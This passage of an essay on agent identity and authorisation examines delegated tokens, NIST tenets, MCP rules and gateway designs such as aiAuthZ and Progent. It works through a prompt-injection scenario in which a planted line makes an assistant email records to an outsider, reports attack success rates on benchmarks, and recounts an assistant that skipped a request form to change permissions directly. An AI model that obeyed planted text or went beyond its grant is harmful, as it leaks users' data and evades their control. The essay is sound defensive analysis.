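The comparison with a browser is also weakest in the case of the line about Bob. Browsers keep sites apart, so code on a page in one tab ordinarily cannot read or operate the webmail in another. A browser agent can cross that boundary because it reads the first page and then clicks in the second using Maria's session. Text that a browser would only have displayed can therefore cause the agent to send an email. Safari's autofill has no comparable weakness, because the text of a product review cannot change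 the address it fills in.

NIST would rather give agents their own identities and credentials, tied to the user's, and considers existing standards a good start for companies. It concedes that this is harder for consumer services such as shops, which have little or no control over the agents their customers bring and may struggle to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials that a service could link to a user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST expects credential sharing to continue unless the secure method is also the easy one. The practical argument for the tool view therefore still holds for now, because a customer of the clinic that has no interface for programs has no better option.

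### An agent that says what it is

Much of this criticism is about concealment, which the tool view does not require. An agent could identify itself on every request and still claim all of its user's rights. Browsers have long done something similar: they identify themselves to sites, which are then expected to serve them. Labelled requests would let Maria's employer tell her messages from the assistant's and would partly restore accountability.

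But a label also makes an agent easy to refuse. Amazon wants agents to operate openly and to respect a service's decision not to deal with them, and its spokeswoman compares them to food delivery apps, which need the restaurant's agreement. A developer who expects a refusal has a strong reason to leave the label off. The reply therefore also needs a rule, in law or in contract, that a service may not turn away a customer merely because her software is labeled as an agent. The August ruling does not provide such a rule.

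If an agent does not identify itself honestly, a service has to guess whether a request comes from an agent or a person. The user-agent string is easy to falsify. A network address can reveal an agent that runs in a data centre, but Comet's requests come from the customer's own connection. Typing speed and mouse movement offer clues, though a site that relies on them may shut out people who use assistive software. Detection can still work to some extent, since Amazon blocked Muse even though, by Amazon's account, Muse did not identify itself. But it takes a lot of work, and Amazon's staff spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

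Web Bot Auth is an attempt to replace guessing with proof. Engineers have been developing it at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the OAuth standards, on the basis of a 2024 standard for signing parts of a web request. It works as follows:

1. The company that operates an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a known address on its website.
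2. When the agent makes a request, its software uses the private key to sign selected parts of it, such as the name of the site it is contacting, along with the times at which the signature begins and ceases to be valid.
3. The request carries the signature, a list of the parts it covers, and information that lets the site find the public key.
4. The site checks the signature against the public key. If they match, it can apply whatever rule it has for that operator's agents.

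Anyone can copy a user-agent string, but only a holder of the private key can produce a new signature. Signing works best for agents that run on the operator's own servers. If every copy of a browser contained the same private key, a determined user could extract it and sign anything.

A valid signature identifies the operator, but the evidence that Maria is involved still comes from her session. The signature does not show that she asked for this action or that her agent is free of outside influence. If it covers only the site's name, someone who captures it may be able to attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, unless the site checks for reuse. A missing signature does not show that a person is at the keyboard, because an agent can omit it.

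If Maria's assistant signed its requests, the mail service could detect that an agent was trying to write to Bob. If the service logged this and delivered the message, the log would help her employer afterwards but would not protect the records. The service could instead hold the message until Maria confirmed it, which it would not do for a message she typed herself. That might well be sensible, but the service would no longer be treating the assistant as Maria.

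## The view that the agent needs its own identity and a delegated grant

A mail service can hold the assistant's messages for confirmation only if it can tell them from the ones Maria writes herself. On another view, an agent's credentials should let every service make this distinction. The assistant would be a principal with its own identifier, acting under a grant that names both it and Maria. Security engineers call this delegation, as opposed to impersonation.

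South, Marro and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed version of this view in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They argue that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted what it is doing. The usual ways of restricting an agent don't give the service any information. Maria can write limits into her instructions, and the assistant's developer can block certain websites, but the mail service isn't told about either restriction.

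In one hypothetical example, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a physician can, and opens every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the credential had described the agent's limits, the portal could have requested human review of the video. The example shows that identifying agents can be useful even when there is no attack.

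The OpenID Foundation's white paper took the same position in October 2025. South, its lead editor, wanted agents to prove what their users had delegated to them and to remain distinguishable from those users. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, calls its core principles "agentic identity imperatives". NIST reports that companies and identity vendors agree that agents need their own identifiers and credentials. The vendors hope to sell these identifiers and credentials, so their agreement counts for less than their customers'.

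### Three credentials for one message

Maria's employer could give the assistant access in three ways. It could let the assistant use Maria's own token or browser session, as in the tool view. It could create a service account, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. Or it could give the assistant a delegated token that identifies both Maria and the assistant.

With a service account, the message to Alice is sent under the assistant's name. If the assistant serves the whole company, its account probably needs access to the whole company's records. This recreates the problem at Tymshare. A colleague who isn't allowed to read Maria's records could ask the assistant to summarise them, and the document store would check only the assistant's account, which is entitled to read them.

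Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes the same arrangement from the investigator's side. A hypothetical employee, Emily, asks her company's AI assistant for access to a dashboard, and the assistant grants it through a shared administrator account. The change looks legitimate because it came from an administrator account. When someone later asks why Emily can see the data, no record shows who wanted the access or whether anyone approved it.

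Service accounts are still right for some agents. In the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax distinguishes agents that do a job for the business from agents that do a task for one person. An agent that sorts every customer's support tickets belongs to no single employee, so he would run it under its own identity and let it read the queue but change only routing and labels. In his view, an agent that changes an engineer's servers should carry the engineer's identity alongside its own but never borrow the engineer's login. It may propose changes, but they should get the same review as a human's proposals before being applied.

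| | Maria's own session | Service account | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the mail service identifies | Maria | the assistant | Maria and the assistant |
| What the assistant can reach | whatever Maria can | whatever the company gave the assistant for all its users | what Maria and the company both allow, within the grant |
| Log entry for Bob's copy | Maria sent it | the assistant sent it | the assistant sent it for Maria |
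| Effect of cutting off access | Maria loses her session too | every user loses the assistant | this grant ends |

Maria's assistant is doing a task for one person, so on Thakker's test it should have a delegated token.

### Exchanging one token for another

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693, defines a way to obtain such a token. A client gives an authorisation server one token and receives another that suits a particular service. For Maria's assistant, the exchange could work like this:

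1. Maria signs in through her company's authorisation server, and the assistant receives a token that represents her. The standard calls this the subject token.
2. The company's infrastructure gives this run of the assistant a credential of its own, which will serve as the actor token.
3. The assistant sends both tokens to the authorisation server. It asks for permission to send mail and names the mail service as the place where it will use the result.
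4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for Maria. Her token can include a `may_act` field that identifies a party allowed to do so.
5. If the server agrees, it issues a new token for the mail service alone.
6. The assistant presents the new token to the mail service, which can now log both names.

Leaving out some routine fields, the content of the new token might be:

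```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-run-4821" },
  "aud": "company-mail",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "exp": 1790000300,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-run-key" }
}
```

Engineers call these fields claims. The subject, `sub`, is still Maria, because the request uses her authority. The new claim, `act` (for actor), identifies the program using her authority. The `aud`, `scope` and time fields work as in Maria's earlier token, but this token only permits sending mail and expires five minutes (300 seconds) after issue. The last claim, `cnf`, contains the fingerprint of a cryptographic key. The mail service should accept the token only from a client that proves it holds the matching private key.

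The standard defines the form of the exchange but leaves the decision in step 4 to the server. It also allows a client to omit the actor token and receive a token that identifies only Maria, which would again be impersonation. A product can therefore support token exchange without using delegation.

South and colleagues propose that the user sign the grant instead. The existing sign-in token describes Maria, an agent token describes the assistant, and a delegation token refers to both and sets out the assistant's limits. Maria's signature is meant to prevent forgery and show that she knowingly gave the assistant these powers. Under RFC 8693, the authorisation server signs, so the mail service has to trust that server not to issue delegations Maria never made. South and colleagues' proposal avoids this but requires every user to have a signing key and software that clearly shows what they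 are signing.

Another question is what `assistant-run-4821` should identify. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST has asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or tied to a particular task. A new identifier for each run lets investigators separate the run that read the line about Bob from the hundreds that did not, while a permanent identifier lets a company find every grant that one assistant holds. A system can record both.

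### Combining the user's rights, the grant and the company's policy

A token that identifies two parties needs a rule for combining their permissions. Thakker would let an agent do only what both the agent and the person are allowed to do. With the grant written out separately, the rule is an intersection:

*effective permission = user's rights ∩ grant ∩ organisation's policy*

The symbol ∩ means that an action must belong to all three sets. The organisation's policy includes any ceiling on what the assistant may do for anyone. Suppose Maria may write to anybody, company policy allows mail to staff and to employees of partner firms, and her grant allows mail to Alice. If Alice and Bob both work for partner firms, the results are:

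| Recipient | Maria's rights | Company policy | Grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| Bob | yes | yes | no | refuse |
| a private address | yes | no | no | refuse |

Only the grant excludes Bob, so if the token reduces the grant to `mail.send`, the entry in his row becomes a yes and the copy goes out. The rule is sound, but the service can enforce only as much of the grant as reaches it.

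It also depends on current information. If Maria moves to another department and loses access to the records, the assistant should lose access as well. A service that relies on the token's original contents will miss the change until the token expires, which is one reason for short lifetimes. But short lifetimes help little if the assistant can obtain new tokens on its own. Thakker calls a refresh token stored beside a short-lived token "a long-lived secret by another name", and the subject token in the exchange poses the same risk while it is valid.

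Shared agents complicate the rule further. An assistant in a team's chat channel may take instructions from six people with different permissions. South recommends that an agent's permissions be consistent with those of the people who will see its output, which suggests that this assistant should use only material all six may read. However, the `sub` claim can identify only one person, and in October 2025 South found no popular protocol for agents that serve a group.

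### Standards that supply the missing pieces

Step 2 of the exchange assumed that the company could give the assistant a credential. Workload identity is the usual name for proof of which program is running, rather than who is using it. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an established standard for this. Software called SPIRE checks where and how a program is running, then issues it a signed identity document and automatically renews that document. The assistant can authenticate with this document without keeping a permanent password or key in a file.

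The key fingerprint in the `cnf` claim, labelled `jkt`, comes from Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an IETF standard since 2023, though the claim itself is older. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it. With DPoP, the assistant creates a key pair and has the authorisation server put the public key's fingerprint into the token. For each request, the assistant uses the private key to sign a proof covering the type of request, the address of the service, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The tokens stolen from Drift would then have been useless to anyone without Drift's private key. DPoP does not help in Bob's case, because the assistant holds the right key and the proof does not cover the recipient.

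Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), another standard from 2023, could make the difference there. It replaces or supplements the short scope label with a structured description. Maria's token could contain the following:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "mail_message",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipients": ["alice"]
}]
```

The mail service would compare this list with the address on the message and refuse to send it to Bob. RAR requires only the `type` field. Each service has to decide which types it will accept, what their fields mean and how to enforce them. A `recipients` field therefore has no effect at a mail service that has not defined it.

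Transaction tokens are meant for requests that have already entered a company's systems. One program may receive the message, another may check the attachment and a third may deliver it. If they pass along only an instruction such as "send this", the last program has no record that the request came from an agent with a narrow grant. A transaction token would carry the user, the agent and the purpose from one program to the next in signed form. In August 2026, NIST described work on the specification as still exploring ways to do this. Ensuring that the grant's limits survive such a chain is a separate and harder problem.

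The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant connects services that a company uses but doesn't run. If an outside provider stores the records, Maria would normally have to approve the assistant on the provider's consent screen. Under this proposal, her company's sign-in server issues a signed statement about Maria and the assistant, addressed to the provider's authorisation server. That server checks the statement and issues its own access token. The company's administrators can then decide in one place which assistants may connect to which services. In August 2026 NIST listed the grant among emerging standards, along with Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments, which builds on SPIFFE and OAuth.

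These standards already cover the basics of this approach. NIST says organisations can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions that only one service will accept. The specifications for passing a grant along a chain of programs or between companies are less mature.

### What MCP requires

Many agents reach their tools through MCP, often with an MCP server between the assistant and the mail service. The assistant calls the server's "send mail" tool, and the server calls the mail service. Each call needs its own authorisation.

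MCP follows OAuth for the first call. South notes that it requires Proof Key for Code Exchange, which protects against stolen authorisation codes. The assistant generates a secret at the start of the login and sends only a hash of it. It reveals the secret when it collects the token, so someone who intercepts the code cannot use it. The June 2025 version of the protocol also required the client to name the MCP server it wanted a token for. The server needs the same information to follow the 2026 rules, which require it to reject tokens meant for any other service.

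The June 2025 version of MCP forbade token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the assistant's token to another service, such as a mail service. The server has to act as an OAuth client of that service and get a separate token. Otherwise the mail service would be accepting a token that wasn't issued for it, and anyone reading its log might mistake the MCP server for the assistant. Thakker adds that a forwarded token can be stolen from any program that receives it.

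The ban rules out one bad way for a server to authenticate to the services behind it, but it doesn't specify a good one. In October 2025 South found that MCP had not standardised this step and that developers often wrote their own method. A token exchange would suit the purpose, because the second token could still identify both Maria and the assistant. But a server also complies with the ban if it uses its own service account for every call, and then the mail service can't identify either of them.

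MCP's original registration method let any program register itself automatically and receive an identifier, which made it easy to connect thousands of assistants to thousands of servers. South calls this a critical security flaw, because nothing tied the identifier to a developer or anyone else accountable for the program. The white paper described an alternative in which a client's identifier is a web address where its developer publishes a description of the client, and the November 2025 version of MCP adopted this method. It establishes who controls the address, but it doesn't identify the particular run of the assistant.

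### The NIST tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out ten tenets meant as a starting blueprint for workplace and consumer agents. Booth published it on 27 October with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a US research organisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets' combined requirements, and the sample token partly meets most of them.

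| What the tenets require | What Maria's delegated token contributes |
|---|---|
| Every agent is an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for | The `act` claim identifies the run separately from Maria |
| Someone can trace the agent to whoever launched it | The `sub` claim leads to Maria, though a run that starts on a schedule needs a further record |
| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | One service, one operation and five minutes, but any recipient unless RAR lists them |
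| Humans take part when the stakes rise | Nothing, since the company has to decide when to ask Maria |
| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | The authorisation server and mail service enforce the limits, outside the model |
| A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, covers its actions | Names for the record, but no protection for the record itself |

Organisations should apply the tenets according to the risk of a transaction, the agent's environment, and the data and tools it can use. An assistant that looks up train times needs fewer safeguards than one that can send company records to strangers.

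NIST presents delegation as only part of the solution. According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy takes delegation and least privilege combined with separate policy and deterministic access decisions, which always give the same answer to the same facts. NIST also concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratory.

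The same summary describes prompt injection as untrusted input that tricks an agent into expanding its own reach. This description fits an assistant that asks for access to the payroll system after reading a planted instruction, but it fits the copy to Bob poorly, because a token for `mail.send` already lets the assistant email him.

### A perfect token for Bob

Even if the company does everything described so far, Bob can still receive the summary when the assistant reads the document before requesting the token. This is true even though the assistant has a workload identity, a five-minute delegated token and a private key to go with it, and the mail service supports RAR and checks recipients.

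If the authorisation server gets the list of recipients from the assistant, the line about Bob can influence that list as easily as it could have influenced the message. The server then receives a request for a token that covers Alice and Bob, although Maria has never heard of Bob. Maria's sign-in is valid, the assistant is genuine, and company policy allows mail to partner firms, so the server issues the token. The mail service then correctly finds Bob on the list.

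At the Authenticate 2026 conference, an executive of the biometrics company iProov raised a related concern that agents can present valid passkey authentication when nobody has verified their specific intent (reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic key on the user's device. It proves that Maria was present when she signed in, which may have been an hour before the assistant opened the document.

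The design in Emily's example deals with this by fixing the details of a request with her before it creates any authority:

1. The assistant finds the dashboard in a catalogue that contains only items Emily may discover. If two match, it asks her to choose.
2. A policy check confirms that she works on that customer's account and may ask for viewing access.
3. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit, and she confirms it.
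4. The system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request.
5. The request system compares the submission with this record and accepts it once. A different dashboard or a higher level of access requires a new confirmation.

The screen in step 3 would show Maria either Alice's name alone or both Alice's and Bob's, giving her a chance to notice. She has to give the confirmation herself because, as Biometric Update points out, the record means nothing if the agent can press its own approval button. For riskier requests, the article recommends a confirmation the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey device.

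This answer is convincing for a single access request, but an assistant that sends forty messages a day would need forty confirmations, and South and colleagues warn that people who face frequent prompts stop reading them. A company could instead take the recipients from Maria's original sentence, before the assistant reads anything else. But someone would have to turn that sentence into a list, and her wording may leave unclear who belongs on it.

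Even a correct list doesn't restrict what a message contains. An attacker could plant a line telling the assistant to include confidential prices in the summary for Alice, and the token would allow it because it permits a message to Alice. To catch this, the mail service would need information about which records the summary used and which of them Alice may see. The sample token contains neither.

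### An agent seen from outside

So far, one company has run the sign-in server, the assistant's infrastructure and the mail service. Suppose the assistant instead has to upload the summary to a document portal at Alice's firm. The portal can check the signature on a delegated token, but a valid signature shows only that Maria's company vouches for the contents. The portal cannot verify whether `assistant-run-4821` actually sent the request.

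SPIFFE has the same limit. SPIRE can verify a program's identity because it has access to the machines on which the program runs. South writes that outsiders who cannot see those machines must be able to verify an agent's identity, and that SPIFFE does not naturally extend to organisations that share no infrastructure. The white paper discusses federations, in which organisations accept one another's statements, and identifiers that an agent controls with its own keys. Organisations in a federation must agree to do so before the first request arrives. An agent with its own keys can prove that it is the same agent as before, but that gives a stranger no reason to trust it.

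Microsoft and Okta already sell identity systems for agents. South reported that the vendors' systems have limited compatibility with each other and warned that an agent might eventually need dozens of identities. In its reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a gap between the detailed results people expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said standards are "normally" much more mature when his centre begins this kind of project. He said most respondents want to extend existing standards, while a smaller group wants to start afresh.

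Giving every portal Maria's identifier and her assistant's also lets the portals combine their records of what she does, and a central sign-in server may see all of it. As a partial remedy, South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that let the holder reveal only selected parts. The assistant could prove, without naming Maria, that an employee of a partner firm had authorised it. This would protect her privacy but give the portal a weaker record of who was responsible.

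Identification may still benefit the user. South and colleagues argue that a site which now blocks all automated visitors could admit agents that act for verified people. An assistant could then fetch information from Maria's social media account openly. Sites' willingness to allow this depends on their interests as much as on the technology, as Amazon's conduct shows. And if the outside service cannot examine the agent's model or instructions, it learns little about how the agent will behave from knowing that the user is verified.

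### Limiting the damage

Supporters can accept all this and still defend the view, because it doesn't depend on a delegated token preventing every misuse. South and colleagues emphasize resource limits, which are machine-readable rules about which files, tools and services an agent may use. If someone tricks the model, ordinary software still enforces those rules. For example, an assistant that pays for flights through an account with a spending limit cannot exceed that limit, even if a web page persuades it to try.

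Biometric Update describes developers testing an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. If its credential had covered only filing requests, the system would have refused the change. This is a single anecdote, but a narrower credential would block such attempts however often they occur.

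In Maria's case, the benefit depends on the instruction in the planted line. If the assistant uses her browser session, the line could make it delete her mailbox or forward all her future mail to Bob. A five-minute token that covers only sending prevents both. But a token without a list of allowed recipients doesn't stop the assistant from sending out one copy of the summary. Short lifetimes and revocation also help less against disclosure than against continuing access.

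Attribution helps after the event because the mail log would show that run 4821 sent the message for Maria. If the assistant's operator kept a record of what that run read, an investigator could find the document and check whether other runs had opened it. South adds that a company can remove a compromised agent's identity from every connected system, which goes further than revoking its current credentials. The log would not show whether Maria had asked for Bob's copy. To establish that, the company would need a record of her confirmation like Emily's.

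South and colleagues acknowledge that resources are easier to list than tasks. Folders and accounts have names, while "handle the partner's questions" could cover almost any action. They propose that a language model translate the user's instructions into formal rules for the user to review, but they leave the reliability of that translation to future work. A mistranslated rule could be worse than a vague instruction, since the service would enforce it exactly.

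Delegation works well, at least within one company, for establishing three of the five things that Maria's original token had not fully settled: who is acting, for whom and under what grant. It provides no evidence of who influenced the request. It can establish whether the request belongs to the task only if the grant is detailed and the service enforces the details. A company that uses an outside mail provider cannot make the provider recognise a list of allowed recipients, but it can check recipients against that list before the request leaves its own systems.

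## The view that every request should pass through a gateway

A company that checks recipients before requests leave its own systems is using a gateway. People who favour this approach assume that something the model read may already have misled it. A misled assistant can have its own identity and a valid delegated token and still try to write to Bob. They therefore want a component that the assistant cannot alter to decide whether each request goes through.

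### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, observed that existing defences put a barrier around the machine and its users, which gave no protection against a malicious user who already had legitimate access. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do for its user.

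The panel required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run every time, and to be small enough to analyze and test completely. A Honeywell system of the period met none of these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but mostly suspended that check while the operating system was working on the program's behalf. The operating system could not reliably do the checking instead, because it and its supporting software ran to at least 200,000 instructions and testers had broken into it several times. Anderson concluded that any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards.

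Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed a similar principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper added that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also recommended refusing access by default, because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions can let something through without anyone noticing.

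Security engineers now divide the monitor's work between two roles. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. One program can do both, but separating them lets a company set its rules in one place and apply them in many. A decision still has no effect unless the request passes through an enforcement point.

### Bob's copy at the gateway

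Suppose Maria's company runs a gateway in front of its mail service. The gateway holds the token for sending mail, and the assistant has only a credential for the gateway. When the assistant acts on the line about Bob, the following happens:

1. The assistant calls the gateway's mail tool with Bob's address and the summary. The call includes the assistant's credential and a reference to Maria's latest instruction.
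2. The gateway authenticates the assistant and looks up, in its own records, the user for whom this run is working. It ignores anything the assistant has written about that.
3. It checks that Maria's instruction is recent and that nobody is replaying an old message.
4. It reads the name of the tool and the arguments, which include the recipients and the text.
5. It compares them with the policy for this task and finds no rule that permits Bob.
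6. It returns an error to the assistant. The mail service receives nothing. If the message had been for Alice alone, the gateway would have attached the mail token and forwarded the request.
7. It records the user, the run, the tool, the arguments and the reason for its decision.

In credential brokering, the gateway keeps the token and attaches it only to permitted requests. The assistant never has the token, so it cannot use it elsewhere or reveal it in response to a planted instruction.

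The policy could be as short as this:

```
allow read_file  when folder == "approved-records"
allow send_email when to == "alice@partner.example"
                 and cc.length == 0
                 and bcc.length == 0
```

The gateway blocks any call that no rule allows, so the policy doesn't need to mention Bob. The conditions on `cc` and `bcc` are necessary because if the policy checked only the `to` field, the assistant could address the message to Alice and copy Bob.

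The gateway would block the request even if Maria had changed her mind and asked the assistant to include Bob. Somebody would then have to update the policy to allow it.

### aiAuthZ

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes an open-source gateway of this kind and tests it on current models. The gateway, the policies, the users' keys and the secrets for outside services are all kept on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. The design treats everything on the agent's side as untrusted, including the model's input and every call the model makes.

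Each user shares a secret key with the gateway. When Maria gives her assistant an instruction, her software uses the key to compute a short code from her identifier, the session, a fingerprint of the text, the time and a random value called a nonce. The gateway recomputes the code and rejects the message if the two codes differ, if the time falls outside the allowed window (five minutes by default), or if the nonce has appeared before. This stops an attacker from forging Maria's instructions without her key or resending a genuine one they have captured.

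The user's first verified message ties the session to her. From then on, every tool call must cite her most recent verified message, which remains usable for a limited time. Even if a document contains a claim that Maria has approved something, the gateway applies the rules for whoever signed the last message.

The gateway applies those rules in three stages. It first checks whether the user's role (owner, member, guest or system) is on the tool's list of permitted roles. It then checks the arguments, such as file paths, web addresses and recipients. Finally, it limits how often an agent can use each tool. Under the default policy, only owners can use the email, file and shell tools.

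The gateway has two modes. By default, it only decides whether to allow a call, and the software running the agent has to enforce that decision on the agent's machine. In an optional mode, the gateway adds the credentials and forwards permitted calls itself, so enforcement happens off the agent's machine.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios adapted from Agents of Chaos, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse live agents. Each model attempted each scenario five times, and a single dangerous call counted as a failure. The models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them. The most expensive model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, refused half. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models attempted.

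That result was almost guaranteed, because the test treated the caller as a non-owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. Kodathala acknowledges this and argues that the benefit is consistency, since differences between models no longer affect which calls reach the tools.

A second test shows more clearly what the signed messages add. The full design blocked all nine attacks in a set from the same study, while a version that checked arguments but not senders blocked four. In the other five, someone posed as an authorised user and asked for something the real owner was allowed to do. A version with only delegation tokens blocked none, but such tokens are meant to be used with a policy engine. Kodathala wrote both reduced versions to resemble rival systems, so the comparison measures the effect of removing a component, not how well those rivals perform.

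Signed messages don't help with Bob, because the line in the document works through Maria's own authority. Only a rule about recipients can stop the copy. Kodathala found the same in a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks with planted instructions meant to redirect them. In the banking tasks, the gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes. It used a list of known payees, and Kodathala notes that any fixed rule system with the same list would have blocked them too.

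The gateway does not detect planted text or stop it from misleading the model. It cannot prevent a harmful but permitted action by an owner, or a series of permitted calls that together do damage. An attacker who takes over the gateway's machine defeats the design entirely.

### Progent's rules for each task

aiAuthZ's policies stay the same until an administrator changes them. If Maria's list of recipients includes Bob because she wrote to him last month, it would let the summary through as well. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that writes a new policy for every task:

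1. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model writes a policy based on the user's request and the available tools.
2. Ordinary software compares each call with the policy. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the software blocks anything no rule covers. By default the agent receives an explanation and can carry on with the task.
3. After each call, a model decides whether the result might require a change to the policy. It sees the call but not the result, so planted text in the result cannot influence this step.
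4. If a change may be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
5. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, compares the two policies. A new policy that allows nothing beyond the old one takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval.

If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* can take effect without approval only when

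*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. The set of permitted calls can shrink automatically but can grow only when someone agrees. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that includes posting a summary to the user's Slack account. A rule first allows Slack messages to anyone. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the system automatically narrows the rule to that name. A later email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this misleads the model that writes the policies, a rule permitting the forward would expand the set of permitted calls, so the approver can reject it.

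The guarantee depends on the first policy. Suppose the first policy for Maria's task lets the assistant email anyone, because the system doesn't yet have Alice's address. If the assistant reads the document before it looks Alice up, a misled model could propose limiting the recipients to Alice and Bob. The solver would correctly classify this as a narrowing, so the change would take effect without Maria's approval. A first policy that allows no email would avoid the problem, but then even adding Alice would need approval.

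On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, a similar benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first policy without any updates brought the rate down to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything untrustworthy. Attacks designed to manipulate the policy updates raised the rate only slightly.

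Progent cannot stop attacks that need no more permission than the task itself. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent toward a different but legitimate hotel. Progent also doesn't protect the text an agent gives its user, so a planted line could still distort a summary.

The main tests used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and later models resist attacks better on their own. AgentDojo attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, without Progent and 0.5% with it. No attacks succeeded against the two 2026 models in Kodathala's banking test, even without a gateway, though that test had only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks. A gateway therefore prevents fewer attacks on this benchmark than it did two years ago. In Kodathala's other scenarios, however, several 2026 models attempted half or more of the dangerous calls, so resistance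 to one kind of attack doesn't carry over to all of them.

### A proposal from networking

In August 2026, Tran and colleagues proposed applying the same approach to everything an agent sends, including messages to other agents. Each agent would have a sidecar, a program that runs beside it and intercepts its outgoing requests. A control plane that the agents cannot reach would set and distribute the policies, and the sidecars would make and enforce the individual decisions.

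The design follows Ethane, a 2007 system for company networks in which a central controller set the rules and simple switches applied them. Ethane's central argument was that such rules work only if all traffic passes through an enforcement point. A well-known argument in networking against this kind of design is that a function belongs in the programs at either end of a connection when only they can perform it completely. Tran and colleagues reply that an agent is the wrong place to block leaks, because a manipulated agent cannot reliably block its own.

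The sidecar would use a fixed check where a clear rule applies. For example, a list of recipients would be enough to refuse Bob. The sidecar would send other requests to a "semantic engine", which takes into account who is sending what kind of information to whom, and for what purpose. The engine might let medical details reach a health application but remove them from a message to a restaurant-booking service. For Maria, it might remove confidential prices from Alice's copy, which a list of recipients cannot do.

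The semantic engine weakens the case for the design, however. It would use approved models supplied by the control plane, so some decisions would again depend on a model's judgement. Tran and colleagues concede that an attacker could manipulate the context the agent passes to the engine, causing it to approve a disclosure it should refuse. They also limit the design to outgoing requests, because checking incoming material would require cooperation from senders who may be malicious. They present the design as a starting point for research and report no measurements.

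### Where the gateway sits

A check can go in several places between the model and Bob's inbox. Its position determines what it can examine and how an agent might avoid it.

| Position | What it can examine | What can go around it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | Every tool call and its arguments, including calls to built-in tools | Actions by programs that a tool starts, or changes to the agent's software |
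| A proxy between the agent and its MCP tools | The name and arguments of each call that passes through it | Built-in tools and direct connections to a service |
| The network boundary | The destination of outgoing traffic, and the recipient and text if it can decrypt them | Local actions, such as deleting a file, and any other network connection |
| The service itself | The message in the form in which it will go out | Other services, such as a file-sharing site |

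Progent can run in either of the first two positions. A developer can build it into an agent with a few lines of code, and it then covers built-in tools. A user can instead place it in front of an existing product as a proxy, which requires no changes to the product but leaves any built-in tools unchecked.

Kodathala criticises checks inside the agent's software because they run in an environment that an attacker can influence through the model. Shi and colleagues assume that attackers can plant text but cannot modify the agent, which makes an internal check reasonable. That assumption is less safe for an agent that can run commands on its own machine, because it might change the files that contain the check. Kodathala argues that running the check on a separate machine is more secure, but did not test it against an internal check.

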